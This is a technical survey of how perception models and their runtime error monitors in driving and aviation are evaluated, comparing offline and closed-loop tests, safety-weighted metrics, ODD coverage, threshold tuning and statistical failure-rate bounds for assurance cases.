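Most tests of a perception model produce *component-level* scores, which rate it one image at a time, for example by the share of pedestrians it finds or the number of pixels by which it misplaces a runway corner. Measuring a *system-level* result, such as whether anyone gets hurt, requires a complete vehicle or a simulation of one. Component scores are much easier to obtain, so developers would like to use them to predict system-level results. In the simulated car and drone experiments of Guerin and colleagues, the two kinds of score led to different verdicts on the same monitor. Other researchers have compared them across many driving systems and found agreement ranging from almost none to fairly strong, depending on the component score.

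### What an average error rate leaves out

An average error rate gives a harmless miss the same weight as a dangerous one, as frame scoring did for the braking car. It also doesn't show whether errors cluster in time. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the car can still brake in time unless the detector misses the pedestrian five times in a row. The chance of that depends on how one miss relates to the next:

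| Relation between misses | Calculation | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05⁵ | About 3 in 10 million |
| After a miss, the next frame is a miss 80% of the time | 0.05 × 0.8⁴ | About 2 in 100 |
| Fully correlated | 0.05 | 5 in 100 |

The detector in the last row misses some pedestrians in every frame, perhaps because of their dark clothing, and never misses the others. It has the same average score as the detector in the first row but is 160,000 times as likely to miss a pedestrian five frames in a row. Consecutive video frames look almost alike, so a detector that fails on one will often fail on the next. An average can also make a detector look worse than it is. A detector with a 20% miss rate would miss a pedestrian five frames in a row only about 3 times in 10,000 if its misses were independent, far less often than either detector whose misses cluster.

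Finally, a model's outputs affect its next inputs. If a steering network turns slightly too far left, the car moves left, and the next image shows the road from a position the human driver in the training data may never have been in. In a recording, the next image is the same whatever the network does. A survey of driving systems, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), gives this as the first of several structural reasons why tests on recordings and tests in simulation disagree. Another is that a recording contains only one accepted answer. If the human driver waited behind a cyclist, a system that would have overtaken safely gets a bad score. The other drivers in a recording also don't react when the system does something different.

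### Recorded images and simulated drives

Testing on a fixed set of images is called *offline* or *open-loop* testing. In *online* or *closed-loop* testing, the model controls a vehicle, usually a simulated one, and its outputs determine its next inputs. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on three publicly available networks that steer a car from camera images.

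The team generated 90 scenarios in a commercial driving simulator, with different roads, weather, traffic and surroundings. They scored each network twice in every scenario:

- *Offline*, the network received a fixed sequence of images, and the score was the average difference between its steering angle and the correct one. It passed if the average was below 2.5 degrees.
- *Online*, the network steered the car, and the score was the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane. It passed if this was less than about one metre.

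The team chose 2.5 degrees to match the one-metre limit. They calculated that an error of that size would take a car at 30 km/h about a metre off centre in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time.

| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 | 44 |
| Passed offline, failed online | 40 | 57 | 53 | 150 |
| Failed offline, passed online | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
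| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 | 74 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% to 63% of scenarios, depending on the network. In nearly all the disagreements, the offline test was too optimistic. Of the 76 results that failed offline, 74 also failed online, so an offline failure was a reliable warning. The two exceptions were close to the thresholds, and the team found that the car would have drifted further on a longer road. An offline pass was almost worthless as evidence of safety, because 77% of the 194 results that passed offline failed online, compared with 83% of all 270 results.

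In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree in every frame, but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. The offline score can't reflect this accumulation because it averages the size of the errors without their direction. A network that alternates between steering one degree too far left and one degree too far right gets the same score as one that always steers one degree too far left, but only the second steadily drifts out of its lane.

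These percentages depend on the thresholds, although the team says that halving the offline threshold doesn't change the conclusion. The rank correlation between the two scores, which needs no threshold, was above 0 but below 0.5 for each network. A correlation of 1 would mean that both tests put the scenarios in the same order, and 0 that the orders are unrelated. A more serious limitation is that the networks, which were trained on a video of real roads, failed more than four in five simulated drives, many of them in rain, snow or fog. Offline scores might separate safe from unsafe drives better for a network that usually stays in its lane.

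Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which developers could skip the online test. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours, and used an algorithm to find rules for when the online and offline tests agree. None of the rules that predicted agreement was right more than 71% of the time. The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, the tests disagreed 95% of the time for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur, which was bad at curves in both tests. Developers therefore couldn't safely use rules learned from one network to decide when to trust offline results for another.

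### Offline scores that came closer

In a replication published in 2023, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella reconsidered some of the assumptions in this comparison and added a small physical car. They found that offline failures did match failures of the whole system, both in simulation and on the car, when the evaluator looked at the stretch of road just before the failure, used similar-looking images, and had accurate labels. This suggests that averaging over a whole drive hides some useful information. Online tests are still needed, though, because an evaluator has to see a failure before knowing which stretch of road came just before it.

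More recent benchmarks test systems that plan a car's path as well as steer the car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for such systems and compares their offline scores with their scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive's main metric, the Driving Score, is the percentage of a route that the system completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light.

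The traditional offline score is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. For seven systems in a table published in 2025, this score was a poor predictor of closed-loop driving performance. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-lowest Driving Score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be ideal because a small error should go with a high Driving Score, but the seven pairs of figures they print give −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is reliably different from zero. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a simple network matched the best displacement errors on a standard dataset using the car's own speed and acceleration, with no data about the road.

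A newer offline benchmark called NAVSIM did much better. It takes a system's plan for the next four seconds and checks it against recorded traffic using this formula:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1, so a plan that causes a crash can score zero, however comfortable the ride. Across eight systems, the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Driving Score. This is the strongest agreement in these comparisons, but with only eight systems, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.53 to 0.98. The Driving Score can also differ by about five points between two runs of the same system, and most of the published figures come from single runs.

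The most striking exception was SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. The table compares it with three of the systems that ranked above it in closed-loop driving. All scores are out of 100.

| System | NAVSIM score | No collision | Progress | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
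| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to excessive caution, because Bench2Drive penalises cars that drive too slowly or run out of time. Their data don't support this explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which beat it in closed-loop driving. According to the paper, the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores also reports slow driving separately and allows more time. SafeDrive may still have been too hesitant in traffic that reacts to it, but the published scores can't confirm this.

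A high correlation with the Driving Score also doesn't imply a high correlation with safety, because much of the Driving Score measures whether a system finishes the route. NAVSIM's collision term alone had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the Driving Score, compared with 0.83 for progress. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so there was little difference to rank them by. Someone choosing the system least likely to hit a pedestrian would need closed-loop collision rates, which the comparison doesn't include.

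Offline scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one system. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo, the self-driving car company, on models with the same basic design but different amounts of training data and computing power. Among these models, the closed-loop failure rate followed a smooth curve as offline error changed, but the relationship did not hold across different designs. A company that has measured the curve for its own models could use offline error to decide which versions to simulate, but a regulator comparing products from several companies couldn't rely on it.

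### Perception scores that take the task into account

NAVSIM scores a planned path, so it doesn't apply directly to a detector that only reports where objects are. Researchers have developed detector scores that give more weight to errors that could affect the vehicle. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compares two of them.

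The first, *Planning KL-divergence* (PKL), uses a path planner to evaluate the detector. The evaluator runs the planner twice, once with the true positions of all objects and once with the detector's output. Each time, the planner assigns probabilities to the places where the car could be over the next few moments. PKL measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities by summing p × ln(p/q) over all the places, where p and q are the two probabilities for the same place.

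For example, a planner choosing between "stop" and "continue" might assign a 90% probability to stopping when its input includes a pedestrian, but only 10% when the detector has missed the pedestrian. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(9) + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector misses a parked car that has no effect on the plan, the divergence is zero. A lower PKL is therefore better, and nobody has to decide in advance which objects matter.

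The second, the *object criticality model*, uses explicit rules. It gives each object a weight between 0 and 1 based on its distance, whether it is on a collision course, and how soon a collision could happen. The evaluator sets a limit for each factor, such as 30 metres for distance, beyond which that factor contributes nothing. Applying the weights turns recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, into *safety-weighted recall*, and precision, the share of reported objects that are real, into *reliability-weighted precision*. If three cars have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 and the detector misses only the first, ordinary recall is 2/3 but weighted recall is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.

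Rønnestad and colleagues calculated both scores for several hundred moments from nuScenes, a collection of real driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They considered only cars and used a detector that works from laser scans. They then repeated the calculation after adding up to three errors near the vehicle, by deleting correct detections or inserting cars that weren't there. Both scores got worse, as a safety score should.

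But the two scores often differed on which moments were dangerous. The table gives the rank correlation between PKL and a combined criticality score, with the sign set so that 1 means perfect agreement.

| Detector output | All scenes | Scenes with at most four cars |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| With deleted detections | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| With inserted cars | 0.25 | 0.20 |

PKL was more sensitive to inserted cars, while the criticality score was more sensitive to deleted ones. Only the criticality model distinguishes the two kinds of error, because it calculates precision and recall separately. This is useful when a missed pedestrian and a needless stop are separate hazards, as they are for the SMIRK braking system.

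Safety-weighted recall and PKL can give conflicting results, as one scene at an intersection shows. Deleting the car nearest to the vehicle from the detector's output lowered safety-weighted recall from 0.998 to 0.720, but PKL improved slightly, from 3.67 to 3.31, because the planner's path without that car happened to be closer to the correct one. The two scores also ranked two detectors differently in this scene. Inserting one false car raised PKL for the detector that had done better on it from 0.68 to 20.74, so the other detector then had the better PKL.

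One could defend either verdict on the deleted car. If the vehicle would have followed a safe path anyway, the missed detection did no harm at that moment. But a different planner might have driven into the car, and a deployed vehicle may not use the planner that the evaluator chose. Rønnestad and colleagues acknowledge that PKL is a safety indicator only if its planner reliably finds a reasonable path. The criticality model does not depend on a planner, but it relies on three limits and a formula that someone has to choose.

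They conclude that both scores indicate safety and that evaluators should use them together. The experiments support only the weaker conclusion that both scores respond to serious errors. No test let a vehicle keep driving after an error, so there were no accidents to compare the scores with. Each score also covers a single moment, so an evaluator has to follow the scores over time to tell a detector that loses a car for one frame from one that loses it for two seconds.

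### Deriving a detector's target from a safety objective

Another approach starts from the acceptable risk for the whole system and works out how good the component has to be. This is straightforward for simple sensors. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with people and only has to stop when a laser detects an obstacle within its braking distance. A simple laser isn't enough for a car that should stop for pedestrians but only slow down for moving vehicles, because it can't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. Stopping for everything would be safe in one sense but would make the car nearly useless. The car therefore needs a neural network, and somebody has to decide how often the network may be wrong.

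*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) relates model performance to system safety for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft is approaching a no-entry sign. The full system can also brake, but the analysis covers only the warning. Pilots must still watch for signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a faulty warning as a minor failure and allows at most one per 1,000 flight hours.

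The derivation begins with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts can combine into a system failure. It divides the permitted risk among the parts and allows the sign recognition to miss a sign on at most 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this limit to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation because an average flight encounters two signs.

In a simplified description of how the system recognises a sign, a camera supplies 12 images, and the network either finds the sign in each image (a hit) or misses it. The system confirms the sign if the network scores at least six hits, in any order. The number 12 comes from an earlier analysis of the aircraft's speed, its brakes and the pilot's reaction time. At 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. If the system has to see the sign from 85 metres away, that leaves about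 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for collecting the images.

The system fails if there are seven or more misses. Let m be the chance of a miss in one image, and assume that the images are independent. The chance of exactly i misses is then C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Adding up the cases from 7 to 12 gives the chance of failure:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

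This equals the limit of 2 in 10,000 when m is about 12.4%. Pai chooses a stricter target of 10%, at which the formula gives 0.5 in 10,000. The main requirements that follow are:

- The network must miss the sign in at most 10% of test images, so its recall must be at least 90%.
- Its true miss rate, over all the images it could encounter, must be at most 12.4%.
- At most 18.7% of the images in a set of 12 may be misses. This is the expected share plus one standard deviation.
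- The test set must contain at least 26,393 independent images.

The last figure comes from a general formula for how far a measured error rate can be from the true one. The number of images must be at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the permitted difference and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets δ to 1 in 1,000 and ε to 1.2 percentage points, which is half the gap between 10% and 12.4%.

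The derivation shows that a 10% miss rate could be good enough here because the system needs hits in only half of the images, though a general benchmark might well rank such a network low. Small changes in the method also affect the allowed miss rate. The earlier analysis of the same system used a rougher approximation, accepted five hits as confirmation, and allowed a miss rate of 19%. For those values, Pai's formula gives a failure rate of about 4 in 10,000, twice the limit.

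The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. If they were fully correlated, a network that missed 10% of images would also miss 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Much weaker correlation is still a problem. Suppose the network can't read one sign in a hundred, perhaps because the sign is faded, and misses about 9.1% of the images of all other signs. Its average miss rate is still 10%, but the system misses at least 1% of signs, 50 times the limit.

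Pai acknowledges that images from the same approach are correlated. He answers that the formula only sets requirements, and that developers must then check the finished system on realistic, correlated data. He also argues that the requirements are conservative, because random behaviour lies between a system that is always right and one that is always wrong. The faded-sign example shows that this argument doesn't hold for the requirement on individual images, because the network meets that requirement but the system exceeds the original limit of 2 in 10,000.

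The safety of the design therefore depends on testing that original limit directly, which Pai also lists as a requirement. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, developers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure. The 26,393 images can't replace them, because 12 images from one approach aren't 12 independent samples. The component target is still useful as an early check because it lets developers reject a network with a 30% miss rate before collecting this data.

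The analysis also covers only missed signs. It assumes that nothing else in view looks like a no-entry sign and that the camera works properly. Pai notes that the requirements are too optimistic until they also cover false detections. Lowering the number of hits needed for confirmation would make missed signs less likely but false warnings more likely, and the present formula does not include false warnings.

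### Simulators and planners bring their own assumptions

If component scores are unreliable, evaluators can test the whole vehicle instead, but most system-level results come from simulation, where a vehicle may behave unrealistically. For example, the simulated car of Guerin and colleagues could stop from one frame to the next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that closed-loop scores also depend on the simulator's physics, on the software that turns a planned path into steering and braking, and on chance. Some of the disagreement between offline and online tests could therefore come from errors in the online test.

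Even the scoring rules can change a system's score substantially. Hydra-NeXt has a Driving Score of 65.9 under CARLA's rules, which penalize slow driving, and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's more lenient ones. That eight-point difference is larger than the usual variation between runs and the gaps between several of the systems Wang and colleagues compared.

Ul Haq and colleagues checked one part of their simulation, the images. They matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of real video that had similar steering angles, and compared each network's average steering error on the two. The average difference was about 0.7 degrees for Autumn and 0.6 degrees for Komanda, but 2 degrees for Chauffeur. In a third of Chauffeur's pairs, the error was more than 2.5 degrees larger on the simulated images. An evaluator using this simulator would therefore tend to underrate Chauffeur compared with the other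 two. The check covered only individual steering predictions, not whether the simulated car would follow the same path as a real one.

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) tested that second question with a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car and a detailed simulation of the same car and track. Three networks steered both versions around a closed course without traffic. The steering angles they predicted were statistically indistinguishable between the two, but the paths the cars took differed significantly. Similar predictions on individual images led to different drives, the same pattern that Ul Haq and colleagues found between offline and online tests.

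The team then ran 642 simulations with altered images. Blurring, noise and similar faults caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the physical car than in the simulation. But the physical car was more robust than the simulated one to adversarial images. An evaluator can't correct for this with a fixed safety margin, because the simulation underestimated the risk from image faults and overestimated the risk from adversarial images.

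Some of the gap may come from how it was measured. The physical car had no sensor for its position in the lane, so the team estimated it with another neural network. They trained that network on simulator images restyled to look real, so even the physical test relied partly on the simulator. Testing a small car on an empty track also provides little evidence of how well a simulator represents braking at highway speed or the reactions of other drivers.

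Stocco and colleagues still recommend closed-loop tests as the default, ideally with some checks on a physical vehicle. They halved the number of physical tests by using each network's steering uncertainty during the simulated drives to choose which tests to repeat on the physical car. They measured this uncertainty using repeated runs, as in the drone study.

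## How can the assumptions behind an evaluation be checked?

Every evaluation described so far depends on choices about how bad each mistake is, which conditions to test, where to set the monitor's threshold and how many trials are enough. Evaluators can check most of these choices before anyone relies on the result, but it is much harder to check how a monitor will perform on inputs that nobody foresaw.

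### Severity weights

Evaluators should derive each severity weight from the hazard analysis in steps that an outsider can follow, from the model's error to the vehicle's action, the possible harm and the chance that someone prevents it. For example, if the SMIRK braking system misses a pedestrian, the vehicle doesn't brake automatically and a fatal collision is possible, but the driver can still brake. If the evaluators can't fill in one of these steps for some type of error, they should label its weight as a guess.

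Even a complete chain usually ranks outcomes without showing how much worse one is than another. Carmakers sort possible injuries into classes, from none to life-threatening, but the third class isn't necessarily three times as bad as the first. Aviation comes closer to providing a ratio. European certification guidance for large aeroplanes allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. Each limit is 100 times stricter than the one before, which could be read to mean that each class is 100 times as bad. The guidance doesn't say this, though, and the limits may also reflect what engineers can achieve.

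Evaluators therefore need to know how far a weight can move before the verdict changes. For monitors A and B, whose order flips when a mild error counts for a fifth of a severe one, the break-even weight is the number of extra severe errors that B catches divided by the number of extra mild errors that A catches:

(9 − 4) / (66 − 41) = 5 / 25 = 0.2

Monitor B is clearly better with a weight of 0.01, as in the reading of the aviation limits. If the hazard analysis would support any weight from 0.05 to 0.5, which monitor is better depends on the weight chosen within that range.

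Sometimes the order of the classes by severity is enough to show which monitor is better. To check, an evaluator keeps a running total of the errors each monitor catches, adding one class at a time from the most severe to the mildest. If B's total is never below A's, B is at least as good as A under any weights that count worse errors at least as much as milder ones. Here B leads 9 to 4 after the severe class but trails 50 to 70 once the mild errors are included, so the ranking depends on the weights.

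False alarms also need a weight if they can hurt someone. Suppose B raises 30 more false alarms than A. With a weight of 0.1 for mild errors, B removes 2.5 more units of hazard than A, where one unit is the hazard of one severe error. The extra false alarms outweigh this advantage if each has a weight above 2.5/30, or about 0.08. A weight of 0.08 is not extreme for a system that brakes hard in traffic after a false alarm.

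Varying the weights doesn't remove the uncertainty from small counts. Suppose B caught all four of the severe errors that A caught, and five more. If the monitors were equally good at catching severe errors, a five-to-zero split in favor of either one would still happen by chance one time in 16. So even an evaluator who is certain of the weights may need more severe errors in the test.

Publishing separate counts for each kind of error would let readers apply their own weights. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly recommends metrics that let developers estimate the probability of each failure mode relevant to safety.

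### Test data and the operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) also determines which data are suitable. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes it as the framework for selecting, collecting and preparing a model's data. Evaluators can begin by counting how many test items lie inside the domain. In the runway dataset, only 64% of the training images did.

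EASA calls data *complete* if they cover all relevant parts of the domain, and *representative* if the samples are independent and follow the right distribution. A test set with as many foggy landings as clear ones may cover both conditions well and still give a badly wrong average.

To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing each operating parameter into intervals and counting the data points in every combination. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turned this into a complete procedure. They tried it on VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe its domain:

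| Variable | Range | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 possible values | 9 |

Multiplying the intervals gives 55,296,000 combinations. The team reduced this number in three steps:

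1. They treated the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice as fixed, which left 192,000 combinations.
2. They removed states from which the aircraft could not get dangerously close in the time left. At 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft covers about 533 feet in 10 seconds. With a danger threshold of 100 feet, any relative altitude above 633 feet is then out of reach.
3. They removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.

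This left 76,416 combinations. The 1.97 million rows of data from the team's earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. Coverage was 3.36% before the second and third steps, and it fell because more than two thirds of the combinations the data covered were removed as harmless. Low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations weren't designed for it, but it shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its completeness. The procedure also lists every empty combination, and developers can turn that list into new test scenarios.

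The reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, as Stefani and colleagues claim, only if their assumptions hold. The 633-foot limit assumes that the other aircraft flies level. If both aircraft can change altitude at full speed, they close about 1,067 feet in 10 seconds, and many of the removed states become dangerous. The third step is also questionable, because a faulty network's advice could send a pilot who is safely moving away back towards the other aircraft. A test that skips states in which the aircraft are moving apart would miss this error.

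Even full coverage would be a weak result, because a combination counts as covered once it contains a single data point, whether or not the system gave the right advice there. The team therefore calls coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. A camera image also has far more than five relevant variables, and only those someone has identified can be divided into intervals.

Checking whether test data are representative requires information about real use. For simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness, evaluators can use standard statistical tests to see whether the test data and operational records have the same distribution. EASA warns that these quantities may not capture enough about images, because nobody can codify every possible background. It suggests a *distribution discriminator*, which is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that should give a high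 probability to datasets from the system's domain and a low one to all others. Developers can only test it on the datasets they have from outside the domain, so it can reveal a mismatch but can't rule one out.

If the proportions are wrong but known, evaluators can correct them without collecting new data:

overall result = sum over all conditions of (share of real use × result in that condition)

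In the runway study, raising the assumed share of landings in thick fog from 1% to 5% changes the image-statistics monitor's overall Safety Gain from 0.043 to 0.053. An airport's weather records could narrow that range. Adjusting the shares can't make up for a condition with no test data, so the completeness of the test data needs to be checked first.

### Thresholds for threats that nobody has seen

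For a monitor that outputs a score, an engineer has to choose the threshold for rejecting an output. The usual method is to run the model and monitor on a set of tuning images with known answers, try every possible threshold and keep the one with the best balance between caught errors and false alarms. Two common measures of that balance are:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- g-mean = √(recall × specificity), where specificity is the share of correct outputs that the monitor accepts

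A monitor is supposed to protect against threats that may not appear in the images used to tune it. An engineer without examples of these threats can tune it on ordinary images alone, treating the few that the model gets wrong as the errors to catch. A simpler rule, which needs no errors, sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct outputs. This fixes the false-alarm rate on ordinary images but does not control the detection rate.

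*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* compared four sets of tuning images:

- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and the threat used in the final test
- ordinary images and eight other threats
- ordinary images and all nine threats

Combining three image datasets, two networks and four monitoring methods gave 24 monitors. Each was tested against nine threats: three kinds of novel class, three kinds of image change and three adversarial attacks. With four tuning sets and two measures of balance, this gave 24 × 9 × 4 × 2 = 1,728 results. The final test always used images that had not been used for tuning.

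Plain F1 was unsafe to use without checking, because in 116 of 864 preliminary runs it produced a threshold at which the monitor rejected every image. The team therefore balanced the numbers of errors and correct outputs in the tuning set before using F1, and used g-mean as the alternative.

Knowing the threat in advance gave the best results, and a broad collection of other threats didn't make up for not knowing it. Tuning on ordinary images with g-mean did better than tuning on ordinary images plus other threats with the balanced F1 when the team judged the outcome by g-mean (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and there was no significant difference when they judged it by F1 (p = 0.2). Adding the right threat to a tuning set that already contained eight others also made no significant difference, presumably because the others diluted it. The 95% rule gave worse F1 and g-mean scores than tuning with g-mean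 for all four sets.

These are comparisons of ranks, so they don't reveal how many more errors get past a badly tuned monitor. The paper gives full figures for one case, a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance facing a simple adversarial attack, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images. With g-mean, the thresholds led to these results:

| Tuning images | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
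| Ordinary only | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary and this attack | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary and eight other threats | 61.3% | 15.7% |

The monitor has the same AUROC, 0.848, in all three rows, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. An engineer who chose the monitor for that score could find that it misses 9% of errors or 39%, depending on the tuning set. The team picked this case because the tuning sets led to unusually different results, so the gap will often be smaller. They also suspect that ordinary images worked well here because the attack barely changes how an image looks.

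The threshold in the last row is better than the one in the first if a false alarm is more than about 0.6 times as harmful as a missed error. The published figures imply that about a quarter of the test images were errors. At that rate, the threshold in the last row misses about 75 more errors per 1,000 images but raises about 121 fewer false alarms. F1 and g-mean have a fixed trade-off built in, so a developer who has already derived weights from the hazard analysis should use those to choose the threshold instead.

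Developers can use this study's design to test their own systems. They leave out one threat from the hazard analysis at a time, tune the threshold on the others, and test on the one they left out. The worst result is a reasonable warning of how the system might perform on a threat that nobody listed, although its performance could be even worse.

### How much a test without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

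(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. A bound of one in a million takes about three million trials, and any failure makes the requirement stricter:

| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Trials needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |

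The formula's conditions are hard to meet. Three million camera frames take 83 hours to record at ten frames per second, but neighbouring frames don't count as separate trials. The trials must also come from real operating conditions in their real proportions. A bound on the failure rate from three million simulated encounters applies only to the simulator.

The bound also applies only to one fixed system. If developers retrain the model, they can't add the old trials to the new ones. They also can't keep testing new versions on the same test set until one passes. Suppose ten versions are each just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. EASA warns that changing a model after seeing its test results may invalidate the test set, in which case developers need a new one.

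Performance on the training data can't take the place of these trials. Statistical learning theory does provide limits on how much worse a model can do on new data, and EASA gives one that depends on the model's *VC dimension* d, a measure of how flexible it is. With n training examples and a permitted chance δ of being wrong, the gap is less than

√((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

For a model with d = 1 million and 10 million training images, the formula gives a gap of about 0.55, so a model with no errors in training could be wrong on up to 55% of new images. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take more than 100 billion training images. EASA notes that such limits are often too loose for large networks, and points to limits based on a large separate test set instead.

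The stop-sign example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* has a more achievable target. A component must miss fewer than 2 in 1,000 stop signs on German public roads, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it does. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, they must observe fewer than 149 misses. A miss rate of exactly 0.002 would produce 200 misses on average, but the limit is lower to allow for chance variation in the sample. If the component missed none, about 4,600 images would be enough for the same conclusion.

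### Inputs outside the test

A test on German roads doesn't measure how the component performs when the car crosses into France or when Germany redesigns its stop signs. The assurance-case paper assumes, as a worst case, that the component fails on every such input. If out-of-scope inputs make up 0.0005 of all uses, they account for a quarter of the permitted 0.002, which lowers the permitted miss rate on German roads to about 0.0015.

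A check that detects out-of-scope use can recover some of this, but only if its detection rate can be quantified. For the location check, engineers can use fleet records to estimate what share of out-of-scope use happens abroad (50%), and they can measure how reliably the satellite receiver detects that the car has left Germany (99%). Multiplying the two gives a detection rate of 0.495.

Neither factor is available for a detector meant to notice anything unlike the test images. Suppose it catches 99% of images with heavy sensor noise and 20% of images with an unfamiliar sign design. Its overall detection rate could be anywhere between those figures, depending on how often each occurs, and could be even lower if there is a third kind of input nobody has thought of. More testing can't solve this without a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs. The paper recommends using such detectors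 as a last line of defence but calls it questionable to rely on them in a numerical argument.

Developers have to estimate the share of out-of-scope use from records and expert judgement, and the conclusion is sensitive to this estimate. If the true share were 0.002 instead of 0.0005, even a component that never missed a German stop sign would fail to meet the target because of out-of-scope use alone. At that share, the permitted miss rate on German roads would be about 0.0010 with the location check. Developers can run this calculation for several shares before they spend money on more test images.

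Monitoring after deployment can replace some of these estimates with observations. EASA expects a *continuous safety assessment* based on operational data and occurrences, in addition to the assessment during development. Fleet logs can show how often the system meets fog, foreign roads or new sign designs, and can reveal a mismatch with the test data early. For example, suppose the monitor rejected 2% of test images and then rejects 300 of the first 10,000 images in use. That is 100 more rejections than expected. If the images come from separate encounters, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 28.

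An alarm count doesn't show whether the alarms were right, and a missed error raises no alarm. To find missed errors, someone has to label a random sample of the accepted outputs or compare them with another source, such as a map of known stop signs. A thousand cars that each pass ten stop signs a day will make three million passes in 300 days, but many of those will be past the same signs. The public is exposed to failures while this data is collected, so operating a system can confirm that it is safe enough, but there must be other evidence of that first.

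### Recording the checks in an assurance case

A safety case like SMIRK's is one kind of assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim and states its assumptions. The top claim in the stop-sign example is that the component misses fewer than 2 in 1,000 stop signs without giving a warning. Smaller claims about the tests, the conditions of use, the runtime checks and the data support it, each with its own evidence. The table adds these claims one at a time and shows the highest miss rate that the tests may then support.

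| Claim | Evidence | Permitted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The component is used only on German public roads | Organisational controls | 0.0020 |
| Out-of-scope use makes up at most 0.0005 of uses | Fleet data and expert estimates | 0.0015 |
| The monitor catches at least 30% of misses | It caught 85 of about 200 in testing | 0.0021 |
| The location check catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use | Fleet data and expert estimates | 0.0025 |
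| At most 1 label in 1,000 is wrong | Several people label the same images | 0.0015 |

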